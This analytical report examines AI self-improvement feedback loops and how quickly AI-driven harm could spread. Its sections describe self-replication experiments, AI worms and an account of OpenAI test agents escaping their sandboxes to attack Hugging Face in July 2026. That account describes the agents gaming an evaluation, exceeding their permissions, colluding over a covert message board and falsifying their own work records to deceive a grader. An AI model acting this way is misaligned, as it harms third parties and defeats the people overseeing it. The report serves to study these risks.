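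Whether the inputs are substitutes or complements could determine whether s is positive or negative. If they are substitutes, Whitfill and Wu think an explosion driven by software alone is at least possible. If they are complements, such an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as knowledge grows, even with a fixed research effort, which they consider fairly implausible.

Their data can't settle the matter, because they include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and no company publishes how much computing power it uses for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. But a later estimate from the research group Epoch AI, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, attributes about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year to experiments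 and other work that did not directly produce a released model. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over the decade.

Even a much better algorithm may need more chips before it helps. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either training compute or algorithm quality, whichever is smaller. If both are 10, capability is 100, and raising algorithm quality to 100 changes nothing until compute rises too. Real progress is less extreme, but there is evidence that better algorithms help more when there is more compute. One study they cite found that algorithms for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for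 small ones.

The world's supply of AI chips has been increasing about 3.3-fold a year, and better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. This is a feedback loop too, but a slower one, because companies have to build data centres and connect them to power. Local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### What the laboratories' figures measure

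Anthropic has published the most detailed account of how a laboratory uses its own models. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, though Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

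Claude is particularly good at experiments with a fixed goal. In one test, it has to speed up a program that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

An agent's judgement is harder to assess. Anthropic asked models to suggest the next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. An AI judge rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

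These figures all describe how much AI adds to people's work, so they are mostly evidence about k. Even a permanent eightfold speed-up would not by itself make each doubling shorter than the last. Finding s requires knowing how much research each further gain in ability adds and how much harder the next gain has become. Anthropic reports that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, which is one sign of friction.

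Cunningham and colleagues used the poll to make a rough estimate. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. A point on this scale is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Their calculation has three factors, whose product must be above 1:

- The return on research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
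- The response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5.
- The third factor, the gain in research effort from each extra point of ability, is the unknown. It has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, it has raised their productivity by an average of about 9% per point. For that average to be 15%, AI would have to make them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that AI progress was not yet self-sustaining over this period, but that the feedback is getting stronger.

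This conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency range from threefold to tenfold, partly because some cover more of AI development than others. With the tenfold figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold drops to about 7% a point, and the estimated gain of 9% exceeds it. But if AI only doubles researchers' productivity, the gain is about 4% a point, which is below both thresholds.

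### Is progress itself speeding up?

Measuring the models is more direct than measuring the researchers. Staff from METR worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026 to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results, which METR published on November 5. On well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

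The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. This difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

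Anthropic's methods and resources changed along with ability, so a faster growth rate doesn't by itself mean that s was positive. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other causes played a larger part in late 2025. Even if AI accounted for all of it, one new generation of coding agents could have doubled the pace once without causing any further acceleration.

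Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

On November 20, METR published a second report, this time on public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold in a year. The doubling time was once about seven months and then about four, so this too looks like acceleration. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

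Again, several things changed at once, because laboratories had more chips and staff each year and also found new methods. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A single idea like that can raise the growth rate for a while without AI speeding up AI research. Cheating also makes time horizons uncertain, as METR's very different figures for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

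Models were also weaker at tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can use reinforcement learning to improve a model on tasks where a program can check the answer, but this is much harder where success is vague or takes months to appear, as in choosing a research direction. Progress could therefore accelerate in coding and mathematics while the rest of research limits how fast AI can improve itself.

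A more basic objection to all of these measures is that there is no good scale for AI ability, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*. A degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature, but nobody knows whether a point on a benchmark, or an hour of time horizon, always represents the same amount of ability. A time horizon can even exaggerate growth near the top of the scale, because a model that never failed would have an infinite one. If the amount of ability per unit varies along the scale, the measured growth rate is distorted, and steady growth can look like acceleration. The objection is weaker where quite different measures agree, as several now do about the speed-up, but it remains strong against reading a precise value of s from a chart.

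### How far expert opinion ranges

Some well-informed people think very little time is left. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its study of Anthropic. She notes that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic has said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. Mowshowitz (2026) draws a similar conclusion from METR's report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and stresses that METR saw no clear bottleneck ahead.

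Cotra's extrapolation assumes that s is positive and stays positive, which the measurements don't settle. The lack of a visible bottleneck is some evidence for this assumption, but in a growth spurt the bottleneck becomes obvious only after the easier parts have sped up.

Anthropic expects AI to keep making research more efficient while people choose the directions and judge the results. It thinks progress is unlikely to stall and that full self-improvement is plausible. In May 2026, Jack Clark, who co-wrote the company's essay, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help.

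Forecasters were more cautious in August 2025. METR asked how likely it was that effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, who have a strong record of prediction. METR's finding about Anthropic concerns a different quantity, but a doubling within about a year suggests that these forecasts may have been too low. Older surveys predicted even slower progress. One expert panel that *Recursive Criticality* uses to set its timescale gave a median date of 2050 for AI with general human-level ability.

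Sceptics mostly doubt that progress on checkable tasks will carry over to everything else. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and that researchers need to do much more to understand them. Nathan Lambert expects friction to cancel out the gains. Both views are compatible with fast AI progress. Someone could accept every figure in METR's reports and still expect s to be negative once judgement, computing power or the supply of good data limits progress.

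### An agent without a laboratory

All these measurements come from companies with large staffs and vast computing power, or from the models they produce. An agent outside a laboratory, such as a fraudster's, usually works with a fixed model. It can improve its notes, tools and workflow, but these improvements soon run into the limit on growth spurts. Suppose such an agent fails 40 of every 100 tasks, 25 because of poor tools and 15 because its model isn't good enough. Even with perfect tools, it would still fail 15.

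The agent's one advantage is speed. It can use a saved skill on its next task, while a laboratory may need months to turn a discovery into a new model. In the terms of *Recursive Criticality*, the delay is very short, but the supply of available improvements may be small. The agent would therefore probably improve quickly at first and then plateau. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results show that early gains can be large.

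Retraining the model would raise the limit on the agent's abilities, but a lack of chips would hinder an agent much more than a laboratory. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, an agent that can't run large experiments gains almost nothing from being a clever researcher. If the first is right, careful thought can replace some of the experiments, but an AI's thinking also uses chips. The agent could still retrain a small open-weight model on rented hardware, but algorithms have improved more slowly at that scale. More hardware would also let the agent run more copies of itself, which would increase the amount of work it can do at once but not the ability of any single copy.

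Such an agent can still benefit from the laboratories' progress, because the agent or its owner can put a better open-weight model into the existing harness when someone releases one. Open-weight models lag the leading models by 3 to 12 months. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, that lag would leave the agent with between a tenth and a little over half of the leading models' time horizon. Its ability would rise in jumps, as laboratories released new models. Over several years, what the agent could do would therefore probably depend more on the sign of s inside the laboratories than on anything it learned for itself.

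Neither source of improvement is likely to add much during a single incident. Even an agent that kept up with the laboratories, doubling its time horizon every 3.6 months, would lengthen that horizon by only about 5% in a week. A well-chosen new tool might improve its abilities more than that in an afternoon.

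## How fast harm could spread before anyone stops it

An agent that becomes only 5% more capable in a week could still be doing thousands of times more harm by the end of it. This is because the agent can run more copies of itself, work faster than people, share discoveries with other agents, and use each gain to obtain the next.

### More harm with the same ability

If the fraudster has to start and pay for each copy of his agent himself, ten copies do ten times as much harm as one, and the harm stays at that level until he starts more.

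Working faster also multiplies the harm without making it compound. An agent that does an hour of human work in a minute can attack 60 times as many targets a day as a person. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) cites the many thousands of actions that OpenAI's agents took in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, and argues that activity on this scale leaves people less time to respond. But defenders can automate their work too, and the paper finds no measured advantage for either side.

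When agents share what they find, one agent's discovery helps all the others. Suppose 100 agents are looking for a way into the same kind of system, and each has a 1% chance of finding one in any hour. An agent working alone would need 100 hours on average. With sharing, all 100 would have a method as soon as one agent found it, and the chance of that happening in the first hour is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

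Spread through sharing can also be slow. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes groups of 30 agents in which a harmful goal spread through the files they exchanged. The goal eventually reached 60% to 100% of the agents, depending on the model, but it spread to only about one new agent every two rounds, apparently because the agents didn't exchange files more often than that.

Growth compounds when each gain makes further gains possible. A stolen password may give an agent access to a computer that holds more passwords, and stolen money can pay for more copies of the agent. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives a price of $1 to $2 an hour for renting a chip that can run a capable open-weight model. At $1.50 an hour, one copy costs $36 a day. If each copy brings in $72 a day and spends it all on running copies, their number doubles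 daily, but at $30 a day it shrinks by a sixth daily.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) uses the term in its title for an agent that could cover its own costs in this way. People have begun to try agents for trading and freelance work, but today's agents typically still depend on computing power and tools that a person provides.

### What a shorter response time is worth

Suppose an agent controls one computer, and every computer it controls lets it take over another within 12 hours. If each computer does the same amount of damage per hour, the rate of harm doubles every 12 hours. With t for the time since the start and D for the doubling time:

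rate of harm = starting rate × 2^(t/D)

If the rate of harm doubles every 12 hours, it doubles 12 times in six days, a 4,096-fold rise, and six times in three days, a 64-fold rise. Stopping the agent after six days instead of three makes the total damage 65 times as large, so halving the response time prevents more than 98% of it. The rise depends only on the ratio of response time to doubling time (t/D), so making the agent spread half as fast limits the rise as much as responding twice as fast.

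Nothing can keep doubling for long, because the agent eventually runs out of targets. If there are K vulnerable computers, more and more of its attempts hit computers it already controls. A common model of this is the logistic curve, which for an agent that starts with one computer is:

computers controlled = K / (1 + (K − 1)/2^(t/D))

The table compares unlimited doubling with a ceiling of K = 1,000. In the last column, the agent can take over only two computers a day, however many it already has.

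| Time | Unlimited doubling | 1,000 vulnerable computers | Two new computers a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 days | 64 | 60 | 7 |
| 5 days | 1,024 | 506 | 11 |
| 6 days | 4,096 | 804 | 13 |
| 8 days | 65,536 | 985 | 17 |

The ceiling makes almost no difference for the first three days, so responders could not tell from the early growth how bad the attack would get. Stopping the agent on day three instead of day six saves 744 computers, while stopping it on day six instead of day eight saves only 181, because most of the damage has already happened by then. At the constant pace of two computers a day, three extra days would add only six.

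Companies often take much longer than six days even to notice an attack. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days, from a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant. In that time, an agent doubling every 12 hours could double 20 times, or grow about a millionfold, so it would usually reach its ceiling before anyone noticed it.

Faster detection helps less if people then take a long time to decide what to do. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) tested language models on the records of a simulated attack, split into batches covering five minutes of activity. Even the slowest model analysed each batch in under two minutes. But according to the paper, human decisions and approvals typically take up most of the time spent responding to an incident.

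### The Slammer worm

A program can spread faster than people can stop it, even if it has no intelligence. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. On 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer, or Sapphire, began to spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. It was 376 bytes long, about as much text as a short paragraph. It only sent copies of itself to random internet addresses, and it did not learn or improve as it spread.

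*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of computers infected by the Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, during the first minute. This estimate came from traffic that reached networks the researchers were monitoring. Slammer took about ten minutes to infect more than 90% of the vulnerable computers, of which there were at least 75,000. If it had kept up its first-minute pace, it would have spread from one computer to 75,000 in about 16 doublings, or less than two and a half minutes.

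Slammer slowed down for two reasons. As in the logistic model, more and more copies went to computers that were already infected or could not catch the worm. Slammer also sent so much traffic that it clogged the connections it needed. It peaked at 55 million infection attempts a second after about three minutes.

Many networks were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which was quick by ordinary standards. The traffic was unusually easy to recognise. Blocking it relieved the congestion but did not limit the number of infections, because the worm had already reached almost every vulnerable computer. Microsoft had released a fix about six months earlier, but many owners had not installed it.

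Slammer contained no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a journal article by the same team, adds that data-entry terminals for the emergency services failed in Bellevue, Washington. A worm that also deleted files could have done much more harm in the same ten minutes.

Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such fast worms have to be automatic. Code Red, which infected more than 359,000 computers in July 2001, was slower, doubling about every 37 minutes. At that pace, a worm takes about 11 hours to spread from one computer to 359,000, which gives people some chance to intervene.

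### Can AI agents copy themselves?

The Slammer worm relied on a single flaw, so one patch was enough to stop it. An AI agent can try another approach when its first one fails, but it is far larger and harder to copy than Slammer. To spread without help, it has to get access to a suitable computer, move its model and harness there, start them, and keep them running.

AISI tests these steps separately, in simplified form. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers 11 tasks, including passing the identity checks of financial services and buying computing power. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on a new computer and keeping access to it.

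AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent has to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing. If an agent had a 60% chance of completing each of four steps, and the chances were independent, it would finish all four only 13% of the time.

Air and colleagues, who work at Palisade Research, tested the whole sequence in May 2026. They told each agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model and harness onto it, and start a working copy. The Claude models could not copy their own weights, which only Anthropic holds, so they installed an open-weight Qwen model instead. The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task:

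| Model | Took full control of the server | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |

The two older Claude models broke in every time but seldom got a copy working. Opus 4 usually failed to transfer the model, while Opus 4.5 usually transferred it but could not get it to respond. Within a few months, Opus 4.6 had largely overcome both problems. Some models often refused, and Qwen3.5-122B did so in 77 of 124 runs.

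In another test, Air and colleagues gave one instruction to a copy of Qwen3.6-27B in Canada and then left it alone. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next one spread to India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still working when the researchers ended the test.

With Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell along the chain, from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third. But even a low success rate can produce fast growth if agents keep trying. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. If every copy made one attempt an hour and succeeded 6% of the time, the number of copies would double about every 12 hours. This assumes that the copies never refuse and never run out of equally easy targets.

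Suitable servers would probably run out. Each server in the tests had one simple flaw and no defences, and the researchers told the agent where to find it. Few servers on the internet have chips that can run these models. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is finding such servers that an agent can both reach and break into.

These tests measured what agents can do when someone tells them to spread, as a criminal could. An agent might also start copying itself as a way to do some other job. Liu and colleagues gave agents built on 21 model variants the job of keeping an online service running while an automatic process kept shutting down parts of it. Eighteen variants launched extra copies in at least some runs. Only seven completed the job in any run, which required setting up a separate copy that the process would not shut down. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet,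 did so in 70% of its runs.

Agents could fail at the job and still make too many copies of themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash went beyond three copies in 80% of its runs but completed the job in only 20%. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) therefore argues that success rates are a poor measure of this risk. Its risk score multiplies how often an agent copies itself by how far it overshoots, so an agent scores high only if it does both.

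Opinions on the evidence for autonomous replication still differ. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) rated the evidence "speculative" because the two studies it reviewed had conflicting results. But it covers only systems released up to mid-2025, before the models that did best in Air and colleagues' tests. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) also says that agents cannot yet replicate fully autonomously with publicly available techniques. That is still a reasonable description of well-defended networks, but too strong for easy targets.

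Some companies have relaxed their safety policies on replication. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 policy no longer includes replication among the abilities that trigger its ASL-3 safeguards, and OpenAI has moved replication to a research category that does not hold up releases. The rise from 6% to 81% in nine months is a good reason for both companies to reconsider.

### What slows agents down

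In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm around an AI agent and released it in an isolated network of 33 simulated machines. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one graphics chip. In 15 runs of seven days each, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network, with no human help. Each copy could use passwords that the others had stolen.

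The worm took about five days to reach half of the network. Growth was roughly linear at first, then slowed as the copies neared the limit of 33 machines and reached the ones that were hardest to break into. Guan and colleagues attribute the slow pace to the hundreds of model calls each target required. About 56% of attempts to take over a machine failed, mostly because the agent chose a sensible approach but wrote faulty code.

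The model's size is another obstacle. The larger Qwen model in Air and colleagues' tests takes up about 119 gigabytes, more than 300 million times the size of Slammer. Guan and colleagues' worm partly avoided this problem by having copies on machines without a suitable chip send their queries to copies on machines that had one. The attacker also paid nothing for extra computing power, because the worm was designed to use its victims' chips. This removes the $36 a day from the earlier calculation, but the worm still has to find machines with suitable chips.

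A real network could slow such a worm much more, or stop it. Every machine in the test had a flaw, each could reach all the others, and none ran antivirus software. But the researchers deliberately left out anything that would help the worm hide, and a newer model would make fewer coding mistakes. Several times, the agent also changed its own code after an attempt failed, though the test doesn't show whether this made later copies more successful.

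Cleaning infected machines helps only if it happens fast enough. *AgentWorm* (2026) models an infection that passes between AI agents, where a cleaned agent can catch it again. In each round, an infected agent contacts five others and succeeds 84% of the time, so it can infect 4.2 new agents. If defenders clean a share γ of the infected agents each round, the infection settles at this level:

infected share = 1 − c/b, where b = ln(1 + 4.2) and c = −ln(1 − γ)

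If defenders clean half of the infected agents each round, b is 1.65, c is 0.69, and 58% of all agents stay infected. Defenders would have to clean about 81% each round to end the outbreak. Closing the route the infection spreads through would work better, because cleaned agents could not catch it again.

An escaped agent might also do very little at first. In a paper about AI research rather than worms, Clymer and colleagues imagine agents that copy themselves out of a laboratory, gather resources and keep improving. They think such agents might become extremely dangerous only after months or years. Responding within weeks could then be fast enough, provided someone noticed the escape.

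### Cyberattacks, fraud and biological threats

Cyberattacks can be the fastest of the three because every step can happen inside computers, but their speed varies a great deal. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* notes that ransomware, which locks up a victim's files, can finish in under five minutes, while spies may spread through a network over several days. A thief may also slow down on purpose to stay hidden.

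How fast a fraud grows depends on how quickly people can be persuaded to pay. An agent can write to 10,000 pensioners in an hour, but gaining their trust takes longer. Suppose victims send money after two weeks of messages, and the fraudster spends all of it on doubling the operation. The first doubling comes after 14 days, when an attack that doubled every 12 hours would already have doubled 28 times. Running more copies of the agent increases the number of victims but does not shorten the two weeks. Banks can also delay or block payments, which gives defenders more time to intervene. But victims may not realise for weeks that anything is wrong, so even a slow fraud can go on for a long time.

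A biological threat develops slowly at first, then spreads by itself if the disease is contagious. AI speeds up the planning more than the physical work. AISI found that models can write detailed laboratory instructions in seconds, while a human expert needs several hours. In one of its studies, the odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for non-experts who used AI as for those who used only the internet.

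A person still has to get materials and equipment, and running more copies of the agent would not make living cells grow faster. If a project needed two days of planning and 60 days of laboratory work, instant planning would shorten it only from 62 days to 60. Better advice could save more time by preventing failed experiments, and AISI reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

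The slow stage gives people weeks or months to notice. Once a disease is released, however, shutting down the agent would no longer help, because the disease spreads without computers. If cases doubled every four days, they would grow about 180-fold in a month. A computer worm, by contrast, stops spreading once every copy is shut down.

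## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. Hugging Face shut them out after about two and a half days. OpenAI took nine days to work out that the intruders were its own agents.

Two detailed reports on the intrusion came out on August 26, 2026. OpenAI wrote one. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three spent six days at OpenAI and had records of about 1,300 agents. This was far too much for them to read, so they left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the intrusion. They warn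 that these agents made mistakes and may have described the intruders too charitably. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they noted every removal that mattered to their conclusions.

### From a shared note to an attack

OpenAI runs its agents in sandboxes and often gives them no internet access. The agents still have to install software, so OpenAI let them use a shared service that stores software packages. On May 12, an agent in training needed a file it could not reach, and it left a note in this service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the service into a message board.

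| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Left the first request on the shared service | |
| May 26 | Reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity at about this time |
| June 26 and 27 | Took administrator control of the service | On-call staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| July 4 to 7 | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted its tests |
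| July 8 | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | |
| July 11 to 13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| July 16 | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| July 19 | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI to stop the test |
| July 20 and 21 | | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion and said so publicly |

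The new board grew very fast at first. Three hours after an agent posted the first message, 53 agents had joined, so their number had doubled about every half hour. The next three hours brought the total to only 76. OpenAI launched more batches of agents on July 10 and 11, and many of those joined too. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had started, all of which it had meant to keep isolated from one another.

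About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The company had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, with some of its usual safeguards switched off.

On July 10, an agent found login credentials that some Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet, and it posted them to the board. Early on Saturday, July 11, the same agent extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server. Hundreds of agents stopped their other work and joined the attack, and about 700 took part in all. Among the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, the share taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90%.

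That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. Within 13 hours, the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions that the agents took between July 9 and July 13, according to the company's account, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. That is an average of one every 22 seconds, and the true rate was probably higher because some actions left no record.

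The attack slowed before Hugging Face ended it. At around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them, but they don't know which. The shutdown can't have been a deliberate response by OpenAI, because OpenAI did not yet know about the attack.

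### A test that many agents could not pass

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each one had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw, then retrieve a piece of text called a flag to prove it had succeeded. OpenAI uses the test to find out how dangerous a model could be, so it had switched off the safeguards against hacking.

No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks can't be solved in the intended way. That is more than the 22% that went unsolved, so models may have passed some of these tasks by other means.

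The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI had provided some of them with enough computing power to keep going for days. The longer an agent worked on its task, the more likely it was to look for ways out of its sandbox and find the board.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. They could have submitted these flags, but some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had got its flag in the wrong way. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag, because they expected the grader to find the evidence.

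OpenAI had never set up that check, so any agent that submitted its flag would have passed, however it had obtained the flag. The agents still spent days looking for ways to deceive a grader that did not exist, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how that grader worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

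OpenAI (2026) first gave a different account of the motive, saying on July 21 that the models had sought the test's solutions in Hugging Face's database. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It identified learning about the grader as the main motive for roughly 60% and finding solutions as the main motive for roughly 30%. The two motives were hard to separate, however, and the investigators had little time to check the results.

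The misunderstanding also complicates the usual advice about reward hacking, which is to make the score harder to cheat. The agents acted as if the grader checked how they got their flags, although it didn't, and that led them to do more damage than handing in a stolen answer would have. A real check would have made the score more accurate, but a stricter grader helps only if the agent also has an acceptable way to give up.

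### Objections that rarely changed anything

The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was not part of their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Others were inconsistent about what they would refuse. When one agent proposed emailing a real researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed the email as manipulation, and the first complied, although both were using the board from which the agents organised the attack.

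Messages from other agents could override an agent's doubts. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent paused because it had no permission to harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. Vaid suggested that an accepted cheat may work as permission in a similar way.

Agents also gave up their chances of passing to help the group. Some of the group's experiments were likely to ruin the task for the agent that ran them, so coordinators recruited agents that had little computing budget left or had already seen their flags. One recruiter told an agent to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". According to an AI search of all the records, fewer than ten agents considered alerting a person, and none did.

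### How far this was self-improvement

By a broad definition, the agents improved themselves. They used the message board as a shared memory, wrote tools for one another, and kept changing how they worked together. They invented personal mailboxes, let one agent pause another's plan, and began to sign messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another. An agent that was running low on computing budget passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer later organised hundreds of other agents.

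The agents' attempts to falsify the records of their own work are the clearest example of one discovery building on another. On July 9, an agent shared a tool that could add false text to these records. About a day and a half later, another agent found a way to hide the real text as well. Within seven more hours, a third agent could make its record show one command while it ran a different one. About 7% of the agents in the investigators' data used these tools, although the investigators found only small tests. At least three agents seem to have learned to add false text earlier, but their methods did not spread, perhaps because they had not posted code that was easy to reuse.

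Later agents could also use what earlier agents had discovered. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that the earlier ones had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of the shared service.

None of this changed the model's weights, and the agents were not necessarily more capable on July 13 than on July 8. But they had more information and better tools, and there were more of them. The number of agents on the board grew partly because OpenAI kept launching them, whereas a worm has to make its own copies. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. But they did not compare the group with the same number of isolated agents, so nobody knows how much the sharing added.

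OpenAI's training had changed the model in a harmful direction before the attack. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward. In another, an agent had to change the time shown on a social media post, but its tools could not do this. It took control of the computer it was running on, changed the time and also earned a reward.

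Rewards like these make a model more likely to repeat the behaviour. When OpenAI reviewed one of the research model's training runs, it found that agents had probed their surroundings in forbidden ways increasingly often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. The research model was also in training while the first message board existed.

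The case combines two processes that ran at different speeds. Over weeks of training, OpenAI unintentionally strengthened its agents' habits of looking for ways around obstacles and getting help from other agents. Over a few days in July, agents with those habits pooled what they found. The first process resembles what Shao and colleagues call misevolution, except that OpenAI, not the agents, ran the training. It is unclear how much the training contributed, because OpenAI has published trends from the runs but no comparison with a model trained without the faulty rewards. The outside investigators did not examine the training.

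### The chances to stop it

OpenAI had several warnings. The first came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. This information did not reach the people who later led the response to the July outage.

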